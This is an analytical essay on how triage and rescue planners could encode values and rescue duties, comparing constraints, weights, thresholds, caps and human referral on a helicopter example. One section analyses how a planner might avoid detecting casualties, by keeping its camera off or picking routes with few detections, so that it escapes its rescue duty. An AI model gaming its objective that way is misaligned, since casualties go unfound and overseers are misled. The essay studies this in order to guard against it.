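Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, take the final choice away from the language model. The model rates every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, after seeing five similar examples with ratings. A formula then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the target:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - t_i)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the option's rating on attribute *i* and $t_i$ is the target. Suppose the two attributes are care for the current patient and number of lives saved. The model rates staying at 0.9 and 0.3, and searching at 0.2 and 0.8. If the target is 0.8 and 0.6, staying is 0.32 away and searching is 0.63 away, so the software stays. If the target is 0.4 and 0.9, staying is 0.78 away and searching is 0.22 away, so the software searches.

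An operator can inspect the ratings and can change the target without running the language model again. The method also resists a bias that Adams and colleagues found in prompted models, which did poorly on low targets because they tended to choose options that rated highly on every value.

But choosing the option closest to the target can mean rejecting a plan that would save more people and care for the current patient equally well. Suppose the target is still 0.8 for care of the current patient and 0.6 for lives saved. Two plans both rate 0.8 on care, but one rates 0.5 on lives saved and the other 1.0. The formula picks the first because 0.5 is closer to 0.6. A person with a moderate concern for numbers would not turn down the extra survivors. Adams and colleagues allow for other formulas, so designers could avoid this problem with a different one, such as a weighted sum of the ratings.

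Their results were modest. In tests built from general moral questions and ratings of chatbot answers, small models picked the right option 55% to 56% of the time across all targets. Llama 3.3 70B reached 59% and 68% on a sample of targets. None of these tests involved triage, but Kitware, where Adams and colleagues work, reports using the same approach in the programme's first phase.

### Whether people would hand over the decision

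Cohn and colleagues tested whether people trust software that shares their values. They represented each person's attribute as a spread of likely choices instead of one number, because somebody who usually tries to save the most lives may not do so every time. Participants then judged decision-makers without knowing that the decision-makers were software.

In a trial with 32 people, including military medics, emergency doctors and nurses, a closer match did not significantly predict trust. The researchers then ran another study with shorter scenarios and added injury scores. In that study, a closer match predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but not clearly for quality of life. When they changed how they measured the attributes and reanalysed the same data, it predicted trust and delegation for both. The reanalysis is weaker evidence than a new trial would be, because they devised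 the new measure after seeing that the first one gave no clear result for quality of life.

McVay and colleagues report stronger results from 64 military medical personnel. Each person answered questions that measured the four attributes, then rated decisions from algorithms set close to or far from their own profile, and from an unsteered baseline. When forced to choose, they preferred the matched algorithm to the baseline 85% of the time. Kitware says the second phase aimed to raise this figure from 60% to 85%, so the result meets the target. The correlation between matching and trust was only about 0.22, which means matching explains roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

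The 85% figure shows that medics prefer software that matches their values to software that doesn't. They might still prefer a human colleague to either. The test also didn't measure how many casualties would live, because the scenarios were about disagreements over values.

In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), 263 civilians with no medical training judged a simulated decision-maker that made either the same choice as they had or the opposite one. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when it agreed with them. Because they lacked the expertise to judge a triage decision, their trust probably reflected the decision-maker's agreement with them more than its competence.

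### Objections to matching a person's values

A medic's values can be wrong even when the software matches them. A medic who neglects casualties from other units may well trust software that neglects them too. Disagreement among experts doesn't prove that every answer is acceptable, because some of the experts may be wrong. Frick and Otsuka disagree about the trapped miner, and one of them may be mistaken. The same technique can also produce values that nobody should want in a medic. To produce low fairness, Hu and colleagues instruct the model that its reasoning should "reflect your prejudices", and they warn that malicious users could exploit such methods.

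Defenders can reply that triage decisions have to be made before philosophers agree. Armies already let medics use their own judgement in hard cases, so an algorithm that accurately copies a good medic's judgement might do no worse than the medic. McVay and colleagues found that people's measured attributes predicted whom they treated and evacuated first in a virtual-reality exercise, so the profiles seem to capture more than answers to a questionnaire.

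This reply works best for one medic's own patients. If an army loads one medic's profile into every machine, his leanings decide the fate of every casualty on the front, which wouldn't happen with ten medics whose leanings differ. Some attributes also make no sense when copied to a machine. A medic may reasonably stay out of danger to protect himself, but an ambulance drone with his score for personal safety would keep away from casualties even when it had nobody aboard to protect.

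An AI system can share a person's values and still make bad decisions. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that anyone delegating to an AI system should weigh its values together with its accuracy and the actions available to it. In the helicopter example with no crew aboard, software could share the commander's wish to save the most lives but estimate that delivering the blood would save 0.20 lives, when the correct figure is 0.50. It would then divert to the casualty, which would save an expected 0.30 lives, 0.20 fewer than delivering the blood.

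Responsibility is a harder problem. If software with Captain Lee's profile leaves a patient in order to search for others, and the patient dies, Lee, the commander and the developers can each say the others are responsible. Lee answered some questions months earlier and never saw this patient. The commander chose the profile but not the action, and the developers chose neither.

A recorded setting could make responsibility clearer than it is now, since a medic's reasons often go unrecorded. The commander who approved the setting could answer for it, much as commanders do for their orders. But the record has to show what caused the decision. In Hu and colleagues' ten-vote method, the software displays one explanation picked at random from those that support the winning answer. Investigators would learn little from that explanation and more from the votes or ratings themselves. Developers would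 also have to answer for cases where the software departs from its setting.

The programme examines whether medics would delegate decisions to software, but the casualties, who bear the consequences, have no say. Civilian patients seem wary of such delegation. Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?* reports a survey in which many people were comfortable with medical AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker on its own. The survey concerned ordinary care, where a doctor is usually available, and a wounded person with no medic available might well accept a decision made by software.

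Casualties don't choose their human medic either. An army could give them more say over software by asking soldiers before deployment which setting they would want. Like the miners choosing before the accident, many would probably pick the one that saved the most lives. A medic's profile might favour the current patient much more strongly than that setting would.

### A dial instead of a fixed rule

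The duty in SOLAS binds every ship's master, and NICE publishes its severity weights, but In the Moment makes the equivalent choice an adjustable setting. Two soldiers with the same wounds could therefore fare differently because their bases had loaded different profiles. The advantage is that commanders can adapt the setting to circumstances. They might favour searching for the missing in the first hour after an explosion, when many of the wounded have yet to be found, and staying with known casualties later, when few of the missing are likely to be alive.

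A profile score has no obvious unit. A search-or-stay score of 0.7 doesn't say how many people the software would leave unfound for the sake of one patient. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, which is separate from DARPA's programme, use a dial that does have a unit. They tell a model how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily. If that ratio is *R* and the probability of an emergency is *p*, the model should send the patient whenever

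$$p > \frac{1}{1+R}$$

With a ratio of 5 the threshold is about 17%, and with a ratio of 10 it is about 9%. A search-or-stay setting could likewise give a current patient 1.5 times the weight of a person not yet found, and commanders could debate whether that was too high.

A model whose dial is left unset still applies a ratio of its own, so it is not neutral. Yamin and colleagues worked out these default ratios from the models' answers to 1,248 case descriptions, and found that they varied widely between models and with the amount of reasoning. Language models' untrained leaning towards named victims varies in the same way. When asked to apply a particular ratio, GPT-5.4 followed it closely, Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini hardly moved unless it reasoned first. An army would therefore have to measure what the software does at each setting.

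It should also restrict who can change the values, and when. Triage software should have no adjustable setting for merit or affiliation, because Article 12 rules them out as reasons for priority. For decisions to search or stay, an army could publish a permitted range and require commanders to fix the value before a mission. If they could change it after learning who was in danger, they could raise it for a friend and lower it for a stranger, and both settings would appear in the log as authorised.

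## Ways to write a rescue duty into a planner, compared on one example

A weight on a known casualty's life is only one kind of rescue duty. Armies, shipping regulators and health services use several others, and designers could write most of them into a planner.

| Kind of rule | What the planner would do | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Attempt the rescue, whatever it costs other people | The shipmaster's duty under SOLAS; the Ukrainian medical battalion that refuses to count lost robots |
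| Lexicographic priority | Maximise the identified person's chance, and use other lives only to break ties | Oregon's second list, loosely |
| Weight | Count the identified person's life as more than one | NICE's severity modifier; a search-or-stay setting in triage software |
| Threshold | Attempt the rescue if the chance of success is high enough | The "reasonable hope" test for continuing a search at sea |
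| Cap | Allow rescues until they have cost a fixed number of lives | None, though Australia keeps its rule of rescue narrow in other ways |
| Referral | Pass the decision to a person | US doctrine on downed aircrew; the MASS Code |

None of these examples is a pure case. SOLAS excuses a master who cannot reasonably help, and NICE and Oregon favour severely ill people, whether or not anyone has identified them. The one-hour evacuation standard is hard to classify because commanders met it largely by adding helicopters and surgeons.

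Rescue duties are strictest where rescuers have few other uses for their equipment. The law can require a shipmaster to stop because a cargo ship that sails on usually saves nobody. NICE has a fixed budget, so it puts a price on each exception. Commanders deciding whether to rescue an airman are in between, and a helicopter carrying blood is closer to NICE's situation.

Diverting the helicopter raises the casualty's chance of survival by *q* = 0.30 and causes *D* = 0.10 expected crew deaths. Delivering the blood instead saves *B* = 0.50 lives. A planner with no rescue duty diverts only if *q* is greater than *B* + *D*. Since 0.30 is less than 0.60, it delivers the blood. Any rule that makes it divert loses *B* + *D* − *q* = 0.30 lives on average.

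### Hard constraints and lexicographic priority

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, keep the task and the moral rule in separate parts of the program. The planner looks for the policy π with the highest value *V*, but only among policies that satisfy a moral principle ρ:

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi)$$

In the strictest version, designers list forbidden states, and the planner may use only policies that have no chance of reaching one. Svegliato and colleagues tried this on a simulated self-driving car. When they forbade both hazardous and inconsiderate driving, the value of the car's journeys, which depended on how long they took, fell by 21% to 28%.

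To write a rescue duty as a forbidden state, designers would have to forbid flying past a casualty whom the helicopter could reach. The planner would then divert and lose 0.30 lives. If they forbade "the casualty dies" instead, the planner would have no permitted policy, because the casualty dies 70% of the time even if the helicopter diverts.

Svegliato and colleagues define the "price of morality" as the largest gap in value, across all starting situations, between the best policy a moral rule permits and the best unrestricted one. For a hard constraint, this could be far more than 0.30. If the blood were going to a bombed hospital where it would save five people, diverting would lose 4.80 lives.

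Lexicographic priority compares options one aim at a time. Suppose the first aim is the casualty's survival and the second is everyone else's. Diverting then scores (0.30, −0.10) and carrying on scores (0, 0.50). The planner diverts because 0.30 is larger than 0, without comparing the second numbers. It would still divert if the casualty's chance were only 0.01, although that would save 0.50 − (0.01 − 0.10) = 0.59 fewer lives on average than carrying on.

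*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains that such a planner drops continuity, an assumption that expected-utility theory normally makes. Continuity means that if someone prefers a first outcome to a second and the second to a third, some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good as the second. Without continuity, preferences can still be consistent, but describing them may take a list of numbers instead of one. So lexicographic priority is coherent, but it allows no exchange rate between the casualty's life and the lives at the clinics.

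Shakerinava and colleagues use lexicographic priority for critical safety requirements, which it suits better than rescue. In their example, the planner first minimises the probability of an unsafe event and then maximises reward. From some positions, going left and going right are equally safe, so the reward decides. Ties like this would be rare in a rescue, because almost anything the fleet does could change the casualty's chance slightly. A lexicographic planner would send every other aircraft to help if that raised the chance from 0.30 to 0.301. A hard constraint to attempt the rescue can be satisfied by sending one helicopter.

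One remedy is to add slack. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), the planner keeps every action that comes within a small margin of the best on the first aim, then chooses among those by the second aim. With a margin of 0.05, the helicopter would ignore a 0.01 chance and deliver the blood. It would still divert for a 0.06 chance, losing 0.54 lives.

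Designers could also let the order of the aims change with the context. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) describes a planner that does this and ranks the contexts in case two apply at once. An army could put the identified person first on ordinary days and total lives first after a mass-casualty attack. Whoever declares a mass-casualty attack would then also be deciding who gets rescued.

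### Weights

A planner that multiplies the casualty's life by a weight *w* diverts if *w* × *q* − *D* is greater than *B*, or equivalently if

$$w > \frac{B + D}{q}$$

The planner would divert the helicopter with its crew only if the weight were above 0.60 ÷ 0.30 = 2, or above 0.50 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 1.67 with no crew aboard. If the casualty's chance were 0.01, the weight would have to be above 60 to divert the helicopter with its crew.

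The weight also limits the loss from each diversion. The planner diverts only when *B* + *D* is less than *w* × *q*, so the loss is less than (*w* − 1) × *q* lives. With a weight of 2.1, the limit is 0.33 lives for a 0.30 chance of rescue and 0.011 lives for a 0.01 chance. The limit shrinks as the rescue becomes less likely to work, which is probably what most people would want from a rescue duty.

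Svegliato and colleagues argue against putting moral rules into the reward, as a weight does, because small changes to a reward can change behaviour unpredictably. They also asked seven planning and robotics experts to make a simulated car obey a limit on fast driving, once by adjusting its rewards and once by writing a constraint. Every constraint produced a car that met the limit exactly, while most of the adjusted rewards made the car too aggressive or too cautious. Adjusting the rewards took 45 minutes on average, compared with 24 for writing the constraints.

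This is weak evidence against weights, because there were few experts and the task favoured constraints. The requirement was itself a limit (at most one violation on average). If the requirement had been to count one person's life double, changing the reward would have been the direct way to meet it.

### Thresholds

Under a threshold rule, the helicopter diverts if the chance of saving the casualty is at least a set value, such as 0.20. It would divert for the casualty in the example but not for one with a 0.01 chance. But the rule doesn't depend on how much good the blood would do, so the helicopter would still divert from the bombed hospital.

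Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise the further problem of how absolute prohibitions can deal with uncertainty. In their example, a skier is endangering several people, perhaps unintentionally, and someone could save them by killing the skier. If killing an unintentional threat is absolutely wrong, how sure must the rescuer be that the skier means to do harm? A confidence threshold, which seems the natural answer, can permit each of two killings while forbidding the pair, because the chance that at least one is wrongful is higher than the chance that either one is.

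Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows that duties to act have the same problem in reverse. Suppose two helicopters are each carrying blood expected to save 0.50 lives. Two casualties in different places each have a 0.18 chance of being saved if a helicopter comes. Both fail the 0.20 test, but the chance of saving at least one of them is 1 − 0.82², or about 0.33, which passes. The planner's decision therefore depends on how its programmers divided up the work. A planner that assesses each flight separately delivers the blood, while one that treats both flights as a single operation diverts both helicopters, for a net expected loss of 0.64 lives.

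If the planner always assessed flights together, it would have to fly all 23 flights that each have a 0.01 chance of saving someone, because their combined chance is about 0.21. More than 13 lives would be lost as a result. Huemer similarly argues that a limit on combined risk would rule out nearly any system of criminal justice, because over millions of trials even extremely careful juries will almost certainly convict an innocent person.

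The alternative is to apply the threshold to each person separately. A lone casualty with a 0.21 chance of being saved would then get the helicopter ahead of five people in one wreck with a 0.19 chance each, although flying to the wreck would save 0.95 lives on average. In Huemer's more extreme example, a 10% limit on the risk to any individual would require a soldier to destroy one of ten cities at random rather than shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent.

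Huemer avoids the problem by giving the duty a finite weight. If certainty of saving someone is a reason of strength *W*, a probability *p* of saving them is a reason of strength *p* × *W*. This is the weighted rule again, and it works because weighted values add up. With a weight of 2.1, each of the two casualties counts as 0.378, less than the loss of 0.60 from each diversion. Together they count as 0.756, less than the combined loss of 1.20.

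*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) discusses a different proposal, which is to ignore chances below some tiny level so that absolute duties can still give guidance. This would stop a planner from attempting one-in-a-million rescues. But the combined chance across a large enough group of flights could exceed the threshold even when no single flight's chance does.

### A cap on lives forgone

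A cap limits the total expected loss of life that a rescue duty may cause. Suppose the helicopter must divert to a casualty unless doing so would bring the month's losses from diversions above 1.0 expected lives. At 0.30 each, three diversions bring the total to 0.90. A fourth would bring it to 1.20, so the helicopter doesn't divert for the fourth casualty.

Svegliato and colleagues come closest to a rescue duty with a planner that has several duties and a tolerance. Each neglected duty adds a penalty, and the expected total must stay within the tolerance. When they tripled the tolerance for the simulated car, the performance lost to ethical compliance, which they call the "price of morality", fell from about 16% to 8% on one journey. A designer could treat each life the planner could have saved but didn't as a penalty and set the tolerance at 1.0.

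That version limits an average, so a bad month could still exceed it. It can also make the planner act at random. The simulated car used up its tolerance by driving faster on one road only some of the time. A helicopter with a tolerance of 0.15 lives for one mission could likewise divert with a probability of one half. A lottery may be fair, but few commanders would want to explain it to the casualty's family. Keeping a running total avoids the randomness and guarantees that the planner stays within the limit.

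With a running total, the order in which casualties appear matters. One flight for a 0.01 chance would use 0.59 of the month's allowance and leave enough for only one casualty like the one in the example. The fourth casualty in March, who is refused the helicopter, might have got it on the first of April. This resembles the arbitrariness Verweij found in a health service that sets its budget before people fall ill.

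To save as many identified people as the cap allows, the planner should favour the diversions with the highest chance of success per life forgone. If it diverts only when that ratio is at least *r*, it makes the same choices as a planner with a weight of 1 + 1/*r*. For the helicopter, the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.30 = 1, which gives the weight of 2 found earlier. A cap therefore works best as an added limit on a planner that already uses a weight.

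### Promises and mission plans

A planner can also protect the person it first set out to help. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) simulate a rescue vehicle whose operator has sent it to fetch a man called John. On the way it comes across Sheila. Their "utilitarian" planner picks her up and misses John's deadline. Their "dutiful" planner accepts an extra rescue only if it can still reach John in time. It therefore leaves Sheila, collects John and then has time to rescue a third person, Max.

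The utilitarian planner does badly here partly because it only compares its score just before picking up Sheila with its score just after, when John is still alive. A planner that compared whole journeys could have included John's death, and might have gone to him first even without a rescue duty.

In the helicopter example, the dutiful planner would deliver the blood, because that was its assigned task and the blood would arrive too late if the helicopter diverted. But if the helicopter had already been on its way to the casualty when the clinics asked for blood, the planner would have kept going and lost 0.30 lives. Its rule protects the earlier promise, so the identified person benefits only if their call came first.

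The US Naval Postgraduate School takes commitment further by writing out the whole mission beforehand. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) sets out a "Sailor Overboard" mission as a flowchart. A drone launches, goes to the sailor's best known position, searches, and then tracks the sailor until a ship recovers them. Each step can end in success, failure or an exception, and each ending leads to a fixed next step. For instance, if the drone can't find the sailor, it reports everything it learned from the search. In a related mission, a drone running low on fuel may land on a lifeboat or drift beside it, and keep a beacon going while its power lasts.

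These drones have a strong rescue duty in the sense that nothing in the flowchart weighs the sailor against anyone else. Brutzman and McGhee describe a navy ship that has to respond to both a lifeboat and a pirate attack, but they write a separate mission for each and leave the ship to decide where to send its drones. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) say that their method assumes competing ethical priorities have already been resolved in the mission plan. Whoever writes the helicopter's blood mission therefore has to decide in advance whether to include a branch for casualties along the way.

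### Referral to a person

The "Sailor Overboard" flowchart begins with the open question "Human decision or automatic launch?" A planner could request a decision from its operator whenever its best plan would leave an identified person to die. It would show the operator both options and the difference of 0.30 lives between them.

Asking takes time. If the casualty's chance of survival falls by one percentage point a minute, a ten-minute wait lowers it from 0.30 to 0.20, and diverting would then save a net 0.10 lives instead of 0.20. Designers must also decide what the helicopter does if nobody answers. When the radio fails, carrying on would mean the planner has no duty to rescue the casualty, while diverting would make that duty a hard constraint.

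An operator who receives too many requests may start approving them without thinking. The planner could send fewer by referring only close cases, such as those where diverting requires a weight between 1 and 3. Diverting to the casualty in the example requires a weight of 2, so the operator would decide. Diverting to a casualty with a 0.01 chance requires a weight of 60, so the planner would deliver the blood without asking.

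The rules differ most when the casualty's chance is tiny or the blood is unusually valuable:

| Rule | Casualty's chance 0.30, blood worth 0.50 | Chance 0.01, blood worth 0.50 | Chance 0.30, blood worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue duty | Delivers | Delivers | Delivers |
| Hard constraint | Diverts, loses 0.30 | Diverts, loses 0.59 | Diverts, loses 4.80 |
| Lexicographic priority | Diverts, loses 0.30 | Diverts, loses 0.59 | Diverts, loses 4.80 |
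| Weight of 2.1 | Diverts, loses 0.30 | Delivers | Delivers |
| Threshold of 0.20 | Diverts, loses 0.30 | Delivers | Diverts, loses 4.80 |
| Hard constraint with a cap of 1.0 a month | Diverts three times, then delivers | Diverts once, then delivers | Delivers |
| Referral of close cases | Operator decides | Delivers | Delivers |

### Why a planner might avoid looking

A planner that must rescue anyone it detects can do better by detecting fewer people. Suppose the helicopter could switch on a thermal camera during the blood run, and would find a casualty like the one in the example 40% of the time. If it finds nobody, it delivers the blood and saves 0.50 lives. If it finds someone, it has to divert and saves a net 0.20. Looking is therefore worth

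$$0.60 \times 0.50 + 0.40 \times 0.20 = 0.38$$

and not looking is worth 0.50. A planner that maximises expected value within the constraint would leave the camera off.

In 1974, Blau found a similar oddity in planning problems where a constraint must hold with a given probability. In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, information has a negative value, and perfect information is worse than a sample. The result started a long argument. One later model avoided the negative value by using a utility function, but *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) argues that this changed the problem.

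The trouble comes from having to act on the information. Iskandar (2026) proves in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* that free information can hurt a decision-maker who must respond to it, but not one who can ignore it. The proof concerns people who judge each option by its worst expected result over a range of plausible probabilities, but the helicopter's case has the same structure. A planner with no rescue duty would lose nothing by looking, because it could still deliver the blood. It might also gain, since some casualties would have a high enough chance to be worth a diversion.

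Whether a weight solves this depends on what the designers count. Suppose a weight of 2.5 applies once the helicopter detects someone. If the planner counts lives saved, finding the casualty is worth 2.5 × 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.65. Looking then scores 0.56 and not looking scores 0.50, so the planner looks. If it also subtracts deaths, as the scoring formula of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues does, an undetected casualty's death counts as one and a detected casualty's death as 2.5. Not looking scores 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. Finding the casualty scores 0.65 − 0.70 × 2.5 = −1.10, because even a rescue attempt leaves a 70% chance of a death that now counts for more. Looking scores 0.60 × 0.50 − 0.40 × 1.10 = −0.14, so the planner would keep the camera off. Both versions would still divert for the same casualty once they had found one.

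The simplest protection is to not let the planner decide whether to look for people. An army could require the camera to stay on whenever the helicopter flies, much as collision rules require ships to keep a lookout. The army should also check how many people each aircraft detects, since a planner could keep the camera on but choose routes where it is unlikely to detect anyone.

### More detections, false calls and second casualties

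The rescue duty leads to more deaths when the camera stays on. If the helicopter finds such a casualty on 10% of its flights, a hard constraint leads to 3 additional deaths per 100 flights. If a better camera raises that rate to 40%, there are 12. The upgrade has then changed the policy without anyone deciding to. A cap would limit the increase, and designers could also review the weight each time they improve a sensor.

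False distress calls are another problem. If the helicopter diverts to a casualty who doesn't exist, it gives up the 0.50 lives the blood was expected to save and risks 0.10 of the crew's without saving anyone. When one call in five is false, the chance of saving someone falls from 0.30 to 0.24, and a weight has to be above 2.5 to justify diverting. A hard constraint doesn't adjust for false calls. Anyone who knew about the constraint could stop the blood delivery by radioing in a convincing false call, and an enemy could use a false casualty as bait as easily as a real survivor. Having a person check the caller's identity would help, but it would take time.

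A rescue duty is also of little use when two identified casualties are within reach and the helicopter can help only one. No plan satisfies a hard constraint to attempt both rescues. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system "unrealizable" and advise the developer to rethink it, but that doesn't help when the helicopter is already in the air. A weight still allows the planner to choose, but it multiplies both casualties' chances equally, so the planner sends the helicopter to whichever has the better chance, as it would with no rescue duty.

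Clinics could take advantage of this. Suppose a doctor radios that a particular patient is bleeding and that she accounts for 0.40 of the 0.50 lives the blood is expected to save. She is now an identified person too. With a weight of 2.1, the blood is worth 2.1 × 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.94 and diverting is worth 2.1 × 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.53, so the helicopter delivers the blood. Clinics would soon learn to report a patient with every request. If they all did, the weight would rarely change the decision, and the planner would in effect be comparing expected lives again.

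### What a rescue duty could gain

Fixed rules make a planner easier to predict. Brutzman and colleagues want people to foresee what a robot will do in any situation and to trace each failure to a particular person. They doubt that reward-driven planners can offer this, since a large enough reward for completing the mission could outweigh the ethical rule. Their software can check in advance that no run of a mission breaks a constraint. The check assumes that the robot can recognise when it is about to break one, which is difficult if it relies on a thermal camera in fog.

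A fixed rule is also easier to audit. Investigators checking a hard constraint need to know only whether a casualty was within reach and whether the helicopter diverted. For a weight, they also need the planner's estimates of *q*, *D* and *B* at the time. Keeping the rule in a separate program may help. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes enforcing social, legal and ethical rules on a system while it runs, which would give auditors one place to look. Svegliato and colleagues warn, though, that a monitor that checks only the next action can miss later consequences. It might order a diversion when the helicopter no longer has enough fuel to return, whereas a planner that included the rule from the start could keep some fuel in reserve.

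The possibility that the estimates are wrong is a weaker reason for a rescue duty. The casualty is plainly in trouble, while the figure of 0.50 comes from a model of patients who may not have arrived yet. If the true figure were below 0.20, diverting would be right. But expected value already includes this uncertainty, as it did for the safety work at the mine. A rescue duty helps only if the model consistently overestimates the benefit to statistical people. It might, because clinics have a reason to exaggerate their needs, but the casualty's 0.30 could be just as inflated. Comparing past estimates with outcomes would correct errors in either direction.

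A stronger argument for a rescue duty is that counting lives leaves out the misery of captivity, the debt owed to someone sent into danger, and solidarity within a unit. Designers who can't measure these values could use a rescue duty to stand in for them. Under a hard constraint, the values would outweigh any number of lives, but a weight of 2.1 limits them to at most 1.1 extra lives for each identified person saved, and people can argue about whether that is too much.

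Trust is easier to put into numbers. Each diversion loses 0.30 lives, so the duty has to save 0.30 lives elsewhere to make up for it. It might do so if trust leads people to call for help sooner. If the service treats 30 casualties between one such diversion and the next, each casualty's chance of survival would have to rise by one percentage point. Alternatively, the duty might stop commanders from switching the planner off. If using the planner saves an extra 0.05 lives per flight, keeping it in use for six more flights would make up for one diversion. Both figures seem plausible, but they are guesses until somebody measures how a rescue duty affects people's behaviour.

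Trust should count in favor of always diverting only if a rule that loses fewer lives would not produce the same trust. With a weight of 1.5, the helicopter would still deliver the blood in the original example. It would divert if the blood were worth only 0.30 lives, for a loss of 0.10 lives. If soldiers trusted that planner nearly as much as one that always diverts, the stricter rule would be hard to justify by trust alone.
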